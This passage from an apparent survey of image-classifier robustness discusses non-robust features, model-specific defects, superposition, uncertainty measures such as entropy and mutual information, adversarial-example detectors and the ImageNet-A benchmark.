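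Tsipras and colleagues also include one strong feature, which equals y in 95% of cases and −y in the rest, and which corresponds roughly to what people can see. Its usefulness, E[y · f(x)], is 0.90 on ordinary data and 0.84 after a shift of 0.06. The sum of the weak features, rescaled to a variance of 1, has a usefulness of 0.95 before the attack and −0.95 after it. Because the sum is more useful than the strong feature on ordinary data, training for accuracy will make a classifier depend on it, even though it is fragile.

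Training for higher accuracy can't remove this vulnerability. Tsipras and colleagues prove that, in their example, any classifier with at least 99% accuracy on ordinary data, including the best possible one, has at most 19% accuracy under the attack.

Yet the only ambiguous original inputs are the rare ones with sums near zero. For a typical input, with a sum of 300 in the direction of the correct class, the weak features alone give odds of e¹⁸ to 1, or about 66 million to 1, in favour of that class. Predictive features can therefore be easy to reverse and still leave almost no doubt about the class of an unaltered input.

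The example also suggests why attacks transfer between classifiers. All accurate classifiers for these data have to use the weak features, so the same shift fools them all. Ilyas and colleagues looked for this effect by training five network designs on the fixed-label images. The designs that classified normal photographs most accurately after this training were also fooled most often by attacks on the original network when they were trained in the ordinary way instead.

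### Attacks that contain no useful pattern

Nakkiran showed that other adversarial inputs work differently. An ordinary targeted attack on a network f lowers the loss L(f, x, t), where t is the target class. Nakkiran trained ten more networks, f₁ to f₁₀, and lowered

L(f, x, t) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x, y)

The first term moves f's prediction towards the target class, while the second keeps the other ten networks' predictions on the original class y. With changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value, this attack caused f to misclassify 98.6% of images. But a new network that Nakkiran trained assigned only 0.8% of the same images to the target class, compared with 52.1% for an ordinary attack.

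Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment with these images, shifting each class's label by a fixed rule. The new network classified only 2.5% of normal photographs correctly, but its answers matched the shifted labels 75.9% of the time. It had learned from the visible content of the images and had learned almost nothing about the target classes from the perturbations.

Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never meant to claim that all adversarial inputs come from useful features, only that such features exist and that fixing defects in individual networks won't remove them. They also pointed out that Nakkiran's result strengthens the link between transfer and learnable patterns, because a new network learned nothing from perturbations that didn't transfer. I think this is the more important outcome of the exchange, since both sides accept that the two kinds of adversarial input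 exist.

Nakkiran also built a task in which faint patterns do not cause the vulnerability. Every image is either all black or all white, with slight random noise in the pixels, and 10% of the labels are wrong. Pixel values run from −1 for black to +1 for white, and a simple classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. But Nakkiran also trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, and a change of 0.01 per pixel was enough to change its answer on almost every test image.

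This result depends on the wrong labels. To fit them, the network has to give different answers to nearly identical images, which puts its decision boundary very close to many of those images. Stopping after one pass through the data gave a robust classifier. Errors in the recorded labels can therefore create a model-specific defect even when, as in this task, every image is easy to recognise.

A separate objection, from Nakkiran, is that every dataset has non-robust features under the formal definition. For any robust feature, one can define another that has the same value on every input the data distribution can produce but a very different value on nearby inputs off the data manifold. This artificial feature is useful and non-robust but adds no information about the data. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that the definition doesn't fully capture what they mean. They rely instead on the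 relabelling experiment, since a network trained on such artificial features shouldn't be able to classify normal photographs.

### Separating learned patterns from defects

If both kinds of adversarial input exist, the next problem is to tell which kind a given image is. Crawford and colleagues do this by asking how much an attack on one network changes the answers of others. They train four more networks with the same design and data but different random starts, and average the probabilities these networks give to each class. Their score is

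JSΔ = JS(F(original), F(altered)) / typical JS for the two classes

Here F is the averaged output of the four networks, and JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The denominator is the average distance between ordinary images of the original class and those of the class the attack produced. Dividing by it corrects for the larger distances that more confident networks produce.

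Suppose an attack makes one network classify a dog as a cat. If the four other networks give almost the same probabilities as before, the score is close to 0 and the attack probably exploited a defect. If their average output changes as much as it does between ordinary images of a dog and a cat, the score is 1. Scores in between are common.

The score relies on the assumption that networks with different random starts learn much the same patterns. Crawford and colleagues cite evidence for this in networks like theirs, but say the assumption may fail where accuracy varies a lot between training runs. They also checked whether transfer predicts the outcome of the relabelling experiment. When they used Nakkiran's method to make perturbations that do not transfer, accuracy on normal photographs fell from 62.0% to 11.3% with random labels, and from 33.4% to 7.8% with fixed ones. Both results are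 close to the 10% expected from guessing.

The next table shows how the mix of attacks on CIFAR-10 changes with perturbation size. A score below 0.10 counts as a sign of a defect, which is the loosest of the three cut-offs Crawford and colleagues report. The percentages in the "defects" columns refer only to successful attacks.

| ε | Standard model: accuracy under attack | Standard model: defects | Robust model: accuracy under attack | Robust model: defects |
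|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% | – | – |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% | – | – |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% | 78.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 61.6% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | – | 14.2% | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | – | 1.4% | 3.5% |

At a perturbation size of 1/255, most successful attacks on the standard model used defects, but at 8/255 almost none did. The robust model showed the same shift at much larger perturbations. Crawford and colleagues conclude that defects often take less change to exploit than features do, and that ordinary attacks tend to use features once the perturbation is large enough to alter them.

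The attack fools the standard model on a little over a quarter of the test images at 1/255 and about nine-tenths at 3/255. The number of images fooled through defects therefore roughly doubles between those two sizes, even though their share of all fooled images falls. Nakkiran's attack also found non-transferable perturbations for nearly every image at 8/255, though in a smaller network. So the falling percentages don't mean that larger perturbations leave fewer defects to find, only that the ordinary attack doesn't use them at that size. The table covers one kind of attack, and a different attack on the same network could give a very different mix.

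The earlier test with small random edits provides evidence that doesn't depend on other networks. Crawford and colleagues ran it at ε = 16/255. Most ordinary attacks survived the edits, but only 3.9% of the images built not to transfer kept the target label. Training with such edits should make a network rely on features that survive them, so an attack that the edits undo probably relied on something else.

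This test uses random edits, which can be tried on any image. JSΔ compares an altered image with its original, so it can't be calculated for a natural hard case, which has no original. But Crawford and colleagues warn that the test's result depends heavily on how strong the edits are, so a cut-off that works for one network may not work for another.

Sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that favours parameters whose loss stays low when they change slightly, provides more evidence that the two weaknesses are separate. At 1/255, it reduced the share of successful attacks with scores below 0.10 from 64.3% to 27.8%. But it didn't make the learned features harder to manipulate: the average straight-line change needed was 0.38 with either standard or sharpness-aware training, compared with 1.61 after adversarial training. If defects and fragile features were the same weakness, it would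 be hard to explain why the method mostly removes defects and leaves the features as fragile as before.

An attack might transfer between networks of the same design, and get a high JSΔ, because it exploits a fault that comes from that design. The relabelling experiment avoids this limitation, because a shared fault alone wouldn't explain why a new network trained on the perturbations can recognise normal photographs. The normal photographs must contain something related to the perturbations.

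### How real the features are

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue that predicting the labels in one dataset may be too low a standard for a real feature. They compare non-robust features to a backdoor, a meaningless mark added to training images so that a network associates it with a class. They propose that a truly useful feature should also help networks that learn in other ways.

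To test this, they built versions of CIFAR-10 that contained mainly robust or mainly non-robust features. They trained networks on each version using either ordinary labels or one of three methods that don't use labels: contrastive learning, which matches differently edited copies of the same image; masked-image modelling, which fills in hidden patches; and diffusion, which removes added noise. They then trained a simple classifier on each network's learned features and divided its accuracy by the accuracy from the original images.

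The lowest of the four ratios was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, non-robust features gave a ratio of 0.645 with labelled training but only 0.141 with diffusion. Attacks transferred well between different network designs trained with labels, but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when the design was the same.

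The comparison with a backdoor goes too far, because networks trained on the relabelled images can classify many untouched photographs. A backdoor mark appears only in images to which someone has added it, so learning the mark wouldn't help a network classify those photographs. Li and colleagues do show that these patterns are mainly useful to networks trained to separate labelled classes. So if an attack fails to transfer to comparison networks that were trained differently from the one under attack, a pattern learned from the data could be mistaken for a defect.

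Springer and colleagues question the sharp division between features people can see and features they can't. A network might respond to small parts of things people recognise, such as the texture of a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. A slight change to the image could reverse that response without visibly changing the animal. The perturbation would look like noise, even though it affected part of a familiar feature.

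They tested this by training classifiers on images relabelled so that mainly non-robust features were useful, then testing them on images rebuilt to match a robust network's internal response to the original photographs. If robust and non-robust features were independent, a classifier trained with fixed labels should do no better than guessing on the rebuilt images, and probably worse. It scored between 11.1% and 14.3% on CIFAR-10, depending on the robustness of the network used to rebuild the images, and between 21.8% and 24.4% on the nine-class version of ImageNet, where guessing would score about 11%. The CIFAR-10 margin is small, so most of the support comes from ImageNet.

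Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove non-robust features from the data. They rebuilt the CIFAR-10 training images to contain mainly the features a robust network uses, then trained a new network on them in the ordinary way. When attacks could move each image a straight-line (L2) distance of at most 0.25, the new network got 48.2% right, compared with 4.5% for a standard network. Changing only the data therefore removed much of the vulnerability to small attacks. But when Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment with attacks that could change each pixel value by up to 8/255, the network trained on rebuilt images got 2.0% right, while an adversarially trained one got 61.6%.

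Li and colleagues take a similar gap as evidence that the data are not the only source of vulnerability. Crawford and colleagues found that fewer than 10% of successful attacks at 8/255 had scores below 0.10, so defects couldn't explain most of the gap. In their view, robust features are partly made up of non-robust ones, and ordinary training on the rebuilt images picks out the fragile parts again. This agrees with Springer and colleagues, and it means that "a pattern people do not notice" may sometimes be an unnoticed part of something they do notice.

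### Interference between features

Another explanation concerns how networks store features. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue that adversarial inputs exist at least partly because networks represent more features than they have neurons. This is called superposition. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of a layer's activity, and when there are more features than dimensions, the directions can't all be at right angles. Activating one feature then slightly activates others. If feature i has strength aᵢ and direction fᵢ, it adds

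aᵢ (fᵢ · fⱼ)

to the apparent strength of feature j. On ordinary inputs few features are active at once, so the total interference stays small. An attacker can activate many at once. For example, if 50 features each overlap with the target feature by 0.1, raising each of them by 0.2 adds 50 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 1 to the target. As in the example with 10,000 weak features, many small changes add up, but here the features the attacker changes may have nothing to do with the target class.

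Gorton and Lewis first tested this in small networks that had to compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. Making the features rarer in the data increased superposition, and the networks generally became easier to attack. Adversarial training reduced both superposition and vulnerability.

The evidence from a real image classifier is less direct, because nobody can measure or control its superposition exactly. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks trained to split a layer's activity into separate features. The autoencoders reconstructed the activity of robust ResNet-18 networks more accurately than that of standard ones, which suggests that the robust networks have less superposition. A strong attack also raised the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351. Both findings fit the theory, but they don't show how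 much of the vulnerability is due to superposition.

Gorton and Lewis think superposition can also explain the relabelling experiment, because the perturbations would activate interfering combinations of useful features. They didn't repeat the experiment, though. For their explanation to work, the second network would need to learn something from those combinations that also applies to normal photographs, even though it starts from different random parameters. That seems possible if both networks store similar features in similar ways, but it still needs to be tested.

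The two accounts may be compatible. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) proposes that adversarial training removes non-robust features because they cause the most harmful interference. On this view, the data contain predictive but fragile patterns, and the way a network stores them makes them easier to manipulate.

### When hidden patterns reduce ambiguity

Medical images show why it matters to separate predictive patterns from ambiguity. In *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) ran the random-label experiment on five sets of small medical images, including tissue slides and chest X-rays. Training on the relabelled images gave a balanced accuracy, which weights every class equally, of 59.24% on the tissue slides (guessing would give about 11%) and 81.62% on the pneumonia X-rays (guessing would give 50%). They didn't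 include a fixed-label version for every set, so some leakage of visible features could have raised these figures.

Mouton and colleagues also compared standard and robust networks on unaltered images. On the tissue slides, the standard network reached 88.55% accuracy and the robust one 76.08%. On retinal scans, the figures were 82.90% and 72.60%. Adversarial training may lower accuracy for several reasons, but they attribute the loss mainly to the network's reduced use of non-robust features.

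If they are right, these features can make an input less ambiguous. A tissue slide whose visible features fit two classes may also contain a faint pattern that separates them. A pathologist or a robust network might then be unsure about the slide while a standard network has good evidence for its answer. This could also partly explain why an existing network had a lower error on CIFAR-10 than the minimum calculated from people's votes, since the votes reflect only the information people could use.

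The extra information can be unreliable outside the original dataset. When Mouton and colleagues tested the networks on images with blur, noise, changed contrast and other distortions, the standard network's accuracy on the tissue slides fell to 24.89%, while the robust network kept 45.78%. On the retinal scans, the figures were 27.72% and 60.90%. The robust network did not do best on the pneumonia X-rays, however. The distortions were artificial and the networks hadn't been trained to handle them, so the gap might be smaller in practice. *Natural Jammers* (2026) looks for the same weakness in unaltered photographs.

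An attacked image's visible content can point to one class while its faint patterns point to another. This conflict doesn't make the image ambiguous if one of the two is known to be unreliable under attack and the other still identifies the true class. When Ilyas and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 photographs, limiting each change to a Euclidean (L2) distance of 0.5, their standard network classified none correctly and their adversarially trained network classified 70.9% correctly. The altered pixels in at least the correctly classified photographs still contained enough information to identify the true class.

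## Ambiguous handwritten digits and measures of uncertainty

If a classifier could detect that an input fits two classes, it could report the ambiguity itself. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) tested whether a network can distinguish blended handwritten digits, such as a shape halfway between a 4 and a 9, from kinds of images it has never seen, since its predictions may be uncertain for both.

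### Uncertainty from the input and uncertainty from limited learning

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the input, and more training data doesn't reduce it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limits in what the model has learned. It is high for inputs unlike the training data and falls when similar examples are added to the training set. A smudge that could be a 4 or a 9 causes aleatoric uncertainty, while a picture of a shoe given to a digit classifier causes epistemic uncertainty. Mukhoti and colleagues point out that aleatoric uncertainty is meaningless for the shoe, because P(y|x) is undefined for an input that the data source never produces.

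The usual measure of how spread out a set of probabilities p is, in bits, is its entropy:

H(p) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y), summed over the classes y

Entropy is 0 if one class has all the probability and 1 bit if two classes have half each. The entropy of a single network's output is called softmax entropy, after the softmax function, which turns the network's final scores into probabilities.

An ensemble is a group of networks trained separately on the same task. It allows a further calculation, which *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) sets out for M networks with outputs p₁ to p_M and an average output p̄:

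H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ H(pₘ) + mutual information

The left side is the total entropy. The first term on the right, the expected entropy, is the average uncertainty of the individual networks, and researchers usually use it to estimate aleatoric uncertainty. The remaining term, the mutual information, measures how much the networks disagree, or equivalently how much information the correct label would give about which network to trust. It is used to estimate epistemic uncertainty.

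The table applies the formula to three ensembles of two networks choosing between a 4 and a 9.

| Network A (4/9) | Network B (4/9) | Total entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 50/50 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| 99/1 | 1/99 | 1 bit | 0.08 bits | 0.92 bits |
| 99/1 | 99/1 | 0.08 bits | 0.08 bits | 0 |

The average output is 50/50 in both of the first two rows, so total entropy is the same whether the two networks are undecided or confidently contradict each other. Mutual information differs between the two cases because it measures the networks' disagreement. In the second row, each network has an entropy of only 0.99 × 0.0145 + 0.01 × 6.64, or about 0.08 bits, and disagreement accounts for the other 0.92 bits of the 1-bit total.

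Someone who had only network A from the second row would see a confident answer. Mukhoti and colleagues prove more generally that if two inputs have the same total entropy, the one with more mutual information has lower expected entropy, so at least one network must be more confident about it. A single network's softmax entropy on an unfamiliar input can therefore be high, low or in between, depending on the training run.

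### Making digits that fit two classes

The supplement to the conference version, *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2023), explains how the team made the ambiguous digits. They used a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses pictures into short codes and redraws them. They mixed the codes of two different digits from MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, and had the autoencoder draw the result. An ensemble of ordinary MNIST classifiers then assigned probabilities to the possible labels for each new picture, and the team randomly sampled several labels according to those probabilities.

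The team filtered the pictures by the ensemble's mutual information to remove mixtures that looked like no digit at all. They also balanced the selection within each class to keep a wide range of entropies. The resulting Ambiguous-MNIST has 60,000 training and 10,000 test pictures. Dirty-MNIST combines it with an equal number of ordinary MNIST digits.

Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella (2022), in *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity*, object that using these pictures to compare uncertainty measures is circular, because the pictures were selected using uncertainty measures. Mukhoti and colleagues had discarded the labelling networks and trained new ones, whose predictions for the ambiguous pictures also had high entropy. This only partly answers the objection, since the new networks had learned from the conflicting labels.

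The ambiguity in Dirty-MNIST is real in the sense that its labels are random draws, so no classifier could always predict them. But an ensemble of networks set the label proportions, and a person might see a clear 4 in a picture that the ensemble split 60:40. The dataset can therefore test whether an uncertainty measure detects conflicting labels, but not whether it detects what people find ambiguous.

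### What softmax entropy and feature density detected

Mukhoti and colleagues trained three network designs on Dirty-MNIST and tested them on clear digits, ambiguous digits and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes. The networks had not seen clothes in training.

They compared softmax entropy with feature density, which measures how close an input is to the training data inside the network. Just before the final layer, the network represents each picture as a list of numbers z. After training, the team fitted one bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution per class to these lists and calculated

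q(z) = Σ q(z|y) q(y), summed over the classes y

where q(y) is the share of training examples in class y. A low q(z) means that the picture's internal representation is unlike those of the training pictures.

The next table gives each measure's AUROC for separating clothes from digits. This is the chance that a randomly chosen picture of clothes looks less familiar, by that measure, than a randomly chosen digit. Random guessing gives 50%.

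| Network | Softmax entropy | Feature density |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 84.23% | 71.41% |
| VGG-16 | 84.04% | 89.01% |
| ResNet-18 with spectral normalisation | 83.01% | 99.91% |

Softmax entropy separated clear digits from ambiguous ones, but the entropies of clothing images overlapped heavily with those of ambiguous digits. Feature density in the ResNet-18 separated clothes from digits almost perfectly, but clear and ambiguous digits had overlapping densities. Mukhoti and colleagues therefore check density first. If it is low, they treat the input as unfamiliar and ignore the entropy. Otherwise, high entropy indicates ambiguity.

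Density worked badly in LeNet because of feature collapse, in which a network gives unfamiliar pictures nearly the same internal representation as familiar ones. Residual connections can prevent this by passing each layer's input forward alongside its output, so differences between pictures are less likely to disappear. Spectral normalisation can also prevent it by limiting how far a layer can stretch small differences. Residual connections probably matter more. In a separate test with CIFAR-10 as familiar data and photographs of house numbers as unfamiliar data, a residual network's density scored 96.08% without spectral normalisation and 97.86% with it, while VGG-16, which has no residual connections, stayed below 90% either way.

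Two further experiments support the distinction between the two kinds of uncertainty. When Mukhoti and colleagues trained on larger and larger parts of Dirty-MNIST, feature density on the digits rose while softmax entropy stayed roughly the same, as expected from the definitions. They also used each measure to choose which pictures to label from a pool of 1,000 clear digits and 60,000 ambiguous ones. Choosing by feature density gave 70% accuracy after 240 labels, but accuracy never rose above about 50% with softmax entropy, because this method kept selecting ambiguous pictures, whose labels did little to improve the network.

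Clothes are very different from digits, though, and feature density gave much weaker results on harder comparisons. ImageNet-O contains photographs of objects outside ImageNet's classes, selected because a network assigned them high confidence. The 2021 version reports a feature-density AUROC of 59.44% for one residual network and 63.15% for a wider one, and the 2023 version reports 71.29% and 73.12%. Softmax entropy scored about 50%, which is unsurprising given how the photographs were chosen.

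### Using uncertainty to detect adversarial inputs

Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, asked whether mutual information could detect adversarial attacks. If attacked images lie off the data manifold, where training does little to constrain a network's predictions, different networks should disagree about them. Total entropy should detect attacks less reliably, because it also rises for ambiguous images that have not been attacked.

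Smith and Gal approximated an ensemble with dropout, which randomly switches off some of a network's units on each pass. They first compared two ways of blending digits. Mixing the codes in an autoencoder produces something like a real but ambiguous digit, while averaging the pixels produces two faint digits on top of each other. Entropy rose for both blends. Mutual information stayed roughly constant along the autoencoder blend but peaked in the middle of the pixel blend, so it distinguished ambiguous digits from unnatural pictures.

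The results for real attacks were much less encouraging. Smith and Gal attacked a cat-and-dog classifier with three methods, then tried to separate the attacked photographs from ordinary and randomly noisy ones. Mutual information had an AUROC between 0.66 and 0.73 on two of the attacks. On the third, the fast gradient method, its AUROC was 0.56 for smaller changes and 0.53 for larger ones, barely better than guessing.

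Total entropy scored only 0.05 to 0.07 on the first two attacks, so the attacked photograph nearly always had the lower entropy of the pair. The attacks had made the network more confident than it was about normal photographs. A detector that flagged unusually confident answers would have done very well here, but an attacker who knew about it could aim for more ordinary confidence.

When Smith and Gal mapped a digit classifier's uncertainty, they found "holes", regions where the classifier confidently labelled nonsense shapes. They attributed these partly to dropout, which samples only a small range of the networks that would fit the data. Combining several separately trained dropout networks filled some of these holes.

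### Why a confident wrong answer escapes detection

Neither term on the right of the entropy formula can be negative, so mutual information can never exceed total entropy. An attack that makes the average output confident therefore also makes mutual information low, however good the ensemble is.

In the third row of the earlier table, both networks are wrong if the digit is really a 9, yet total entropy is 0.08 bits and mutual information is 0. A clear 4 that both networks classified correctly would give the same values, so no test that uses only these output probabilities can distinguish the two digits.

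An ensemble helps only if its members make different mistakes. It is most likely to miss attacks that transfer, which are those with a high JSΔ. Members can also share natural errors, as when every network detects sheep in an empty meadow with high confidence.

Feature density uses more than the final probabilities, but it still depends on what the network has learned to represent. If the network represents the empty meadow much like its training photographs of sheep, the meadow will have a high density. The two-step rule would then classify the meadow as familiar and unambiguous, and accept the wrong answer.

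### Testing whether an answer survives a flip

Running the classifier again on a slightly changed image provides some new information. Bahat, Irani and Shakhnarovich (2019), in *Natural and Adversarial Error Detection using Invariance to Image Transformations*, compared a network's output F(x) with its output on a transformed copy, F(t(x)), where t might be a left-right flip, a small shift or a slight zoom. Their score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence

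D = Σ F_c(x) log( F_c(x) / F_c(t(x)) ), summed over the classes c

which is 0 when the two outputs are identical and grows as they diverge. If D exceeds a threshold, the detector rejects the answer. A confident wrong answer can therefore be caught if it changes when the image is flipped.

For natural errors on ImageNet, the flip score had an AUROC of 0.852, compared with 0.842 for the network's highest class probability. A small extra network trained on the outputs for several transformations raised the AUROC to 0.875. The highest class probability therefore already contained most of the information about natural errors.

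Adversarial errors were easier to detect as long as the attacker didn't know about the detector. The flip score separated attacked from ordinary ImageNet photographs almost perfectly, even when the attacker aimed for a more confident wrong answer. A dropout-based detector did much worse on those confident attacks, and on CIFAR-10 it fell to chance or below. That detector measured how much the network's probabilities varied between passes. Smith and Gal had shown a year earlier that this variation approximates mutual information, so their approach was already failing against stronger attacks.

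Bahat and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about the flip detector. With the threshold set to reject 1% of ordinary photographs, these attackers evaded it every time with invisible changes. Bahat and colleagues then sharpened the probabilities so that the comparison focused on the top few classes. After this change, attackers aiming for a particular wrong class evaded the detector for 53% of photographs and needed visible changes to do so. Attackers who would accept any wrong class could still evade it without obvious distortion.

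Crawford and colleagues later found that most ordinary adversarial images kept their wrong label after random edits, which is further reason for caution. The two findings don't directly conflict, because Bahat and colleagues used an attack designed to find the smallest change that fools the classifier, while Crawford and colleagues allowed fairly large changes. D can also rise even if the top class stays the same. Together, the findings suggest that instability is a sign of attacks that only just succeed, and that larger attacks using learned features can be quite stable.

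The same applies to natural errors from learned patterns. If a classifier relies on the green of a meadow, for example, flipping the image doesn't remove that cue. An unstable answer doesn't establish ambiguity either, because the model's answer may also switch on a clear digit that lies near its own decision boundary.

### What later evaluations found

Weiss and colleagues checked how often high entropy indicates ambiguity in ordinary data. They took the 300 digits with the highest softmax entropy from MNIST's 10,000 test digits and looked for any that might reasonably fit two classes. They found 18, and considered only a few of those clearly ambiguous. Some of the other 282 weren't valid digits, and some were ordinary digits that the network had failed to recognise. The selection was subjective, but even if they missed half of the ambiguous digits, most of the 300 would have had high entropy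 for another reason.

They then created ambiguous images of digits and clothes and compared 16 error detectors on these images, adversarial inputs, and other unfamiliar or invalid inputs. The detectors that were best at finding ambiguity were worse at the other tasks, and vice versa. A low score from one detector is therefore weak evidence that an input has no problems of any kind.

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) ran a much larger comparison, with 19 methods on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. If the entropy formula separates aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty, its two terms should often differ. But for all twelve methods that produce both terms, the rank correlation between them on ImageNet was at least 0.78 (1 would mean identical rankings), so images with a high aleatoric estimate usually had a high epistemic one too.

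Some correlation is unavoidable, because ambiguous photographs are also rarer in ImageNet's training data. Mucsányi and colleagues estimated that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) makes the stronger counter-argument that two valid estimates have to be highly correlated where noise and difficulty occur together, so the better test is whether each estimate is unrelated to the true value of the other quantity. This is a reasonable objection to using correlation alone, but it doesn't show that the methods work, because one pretrained model failed the proposed test badly, with a correlation of 0.985 between its epistemic estimate and the aleatoric uncertainty.

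In Mucsányi and colleagues' benchmark, the feature-density method from the Dirty-MNIST experiment had the lowest AUROC of all the methods, 0.675, at detecting ImageNet photographs that had been slightly corrupted, for instance by blur or noise. A blurred photograph of a dog still shows a dog, so this task differs a lot from telling clothes from digits, but it is closer to what a deployed classifier might meet. For aleatoric uncertainty, almost every method's estimates had a correlation between 0.37 and 0.46 with the spread of human labels.

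Newer methods hadn't become much better at finding errors either. Most had an AUROC within 0.014 of a plain network's when predicting which ImageNet answers were wrong. Two methods did considerably better, but they were less accurate classifiers, and their advantage disappeared when accuracy was similar. The benchmark didn't include the flip test.

### Whether the two uncertainties can be separated at all

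Bickford Smith and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) that the problem starts with the definitions. People use "aleatoric" for both the randomness in the data and the uncertainty a model would still have after unlimited training. People then estimate both with the expected entropy of a model trained on limited data. These three quantities can be very different.

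Suppose two barely trained networks both give 50/50 for a perfectly clear 4. Mutual information is 0, but more training might move both networks to 99/1, reducing the entropy from 1 bit to 0.08. A mutual information of 0 therefore doesn't show that more data wouldn't help, and the first row of the earlier table could reflect either real ambiguity or too little training. Bickford Smith and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which assuming that all the uncertainty would eventually disappear seemed more accurate than relying on mutual information. They still consider mutual information useful for choosing what to label next, where only the short-term gain matters.

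Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, tested 17 methods on data for which they could calculate the correct uncertainties. They define epistemic uncertainty as having two parts: how much the explanations that fit the data differ from one another, and how far the model's prediction is from the average of those explanations. Most methods tracked only the first part. For example, straight lines fitted to data that follow a curve may all be nearly the same and still be wrong. These tests involved predicting numbers, not classes, but an ensemble can agree on a wrong class for the same reason.

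Larger networks may make the problem worse. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) discusses findings that the epistemic estimate can shrink as a network grows, even when training data remain scarce. *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026) describes the same effect and notes that total uncertainty then increasingly follows the aleatoric estimate. Low mutual information in a large network could therefore result from the network's size rather than from sufficient training data.

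One response is to stop deriving the epistemic and aleatoric estimates from the same probabilities. *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) gives each estimate its own parameters and training target. The epistemic estimate is trained on prediction errors, and the aleatoric estimate is trained on persistent disagreement about labels. This greatly reduced the correlation between the estimates on five benchmarks without harming accuracy. But the aleatoric target has to come from annotators or the text collection itself, so the model learns to predict ambiguity that someone has already measured by other means.

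## Unmodified photographs that classifiers get wrong

Uncertainty scores often miss confident errors, so researchers have also collected large numbers of natural hard cases. They can then test other classifiers on these photographs, or alter them and see which answers change. The results depend heavily on how the researchers chose the photographs.

### Building ImageNet-A

Hendrycks and colleagues built ImageNet-A from 7,500 photographs in 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They picked classes that nobody should confuse, because mistaking a Persian cat for a candle is much stronger evidence of a fault in the classifier than mistaking a Norwich terrier for a Norfolk terrier. They also left out classes that overlap, such as "honeycomb", "bee" and "bee house", and classes that often appear in the background, such as "valley". These choices excluded many potentially ambiguous photographs before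 the search for photographs began.

The photographs came from iNaturalist, a website where people record wildlife, and from Flickr and DuckDuckGo, with labels taken from users' tags. Two versions of ResNet-50 classified ten crops of each photograph. Hendrycks and colleagues deleted the photograph if either network got any crop right or gave the correct class a probability above 15%. They then limited how often any one confusion could appear and chose the final images by hand, checking that each was valid, was of good quality and showed only one class. They started with 81,413 dragonfly photographs. A basic filter left 8,925, the computer-generated shortlist had 1,452, and people chose 80 of those.

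Ordinary classifiers correctly label more than 90% of the usual ImageNet pictures of these 200 classes. On ImageNet-A, DenseNet-121 scored about 2%, ResNet-152 scored 6.1% and a large ResNeXt-101 scored 7.3%. None of these networks was used to select the images, so most of the errors weren't specific to one trained model.

Hendrycks and colleagues looked through tens of thousands of candidate images and attributed many of the classifiers' errors to reliance on colour, texture and background. One network labelled a black-and-white dragonfly a skunk. It also labelled a candle a jack-o'-lantern with 99.94% confidence, although the picture contained no pumpkin. Classifiers also associated feeders with hummingbirds and snow with shovels. These examples make learned associations a plausible cause of the errors, but examples picked by eye can't show how common that cause is.

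Adversarial training raised a ResNeXt-50's accuracy on ImageNet-A only from 1.31% to 2.69%, and lowered its accuracy on ordinary pictures of the same classes from 89.22% to 81.88%. If the faint patterns that mattered in the relabelled CIFAR-10 images were the main problem on ImageNet-A, adversarial training should have helped much more. Snow and dark stripes are large, visible patterns, and training against tiny changes does little to reduce a network's reliance on them.

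### Background, object size and missing detail

*Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) tested the background explanation by asking volunteers to crop each photograph to a box around the object. ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 0% to 25.17%. Cropping also enlarges the object, because the cropped image is scaled up to the network's fixed input size. When the researchers kept the object close to its original size, accuracy was 16.94%. They attribute that much of the gain to removing the background and the rest to enlarging the object.

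Some of ResNet-50's gain probably comes from how Hendrycks and colleagues selected the photographs. They kept only those that ResNet-50 got wrong, so its score couldn't fall, and almost any change to the photographs might have raised it. Networks not used in the selection provide better evidence. Cropping raised ResNeXt-101's score from 5.85% to 34.80%, and that of a much stronger network, EfficientNet-B7 with an improved form of adversarial training, from 44.73% to 59.63%. So background and object size matter, although Li and colleagues separated their effects only for ResNet-50.

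Some errors may occur because the network lacks information. Many networks shrink every photograph to 224 by 224 pixels. At that size, 986 of the 7,373 objects the volunteers cropped are at most 28 pixels across. For the 868 objects between 14 and 28 pixels across, doubling the size of the cropped input raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 7.60% to 27.53%. A tiny object that is ambiguous in the shrunken picture could be clear in the original. But lost detail might not explain the whole difference, because ResNet-50 learned from larger inputs and may handle very small ones badly.

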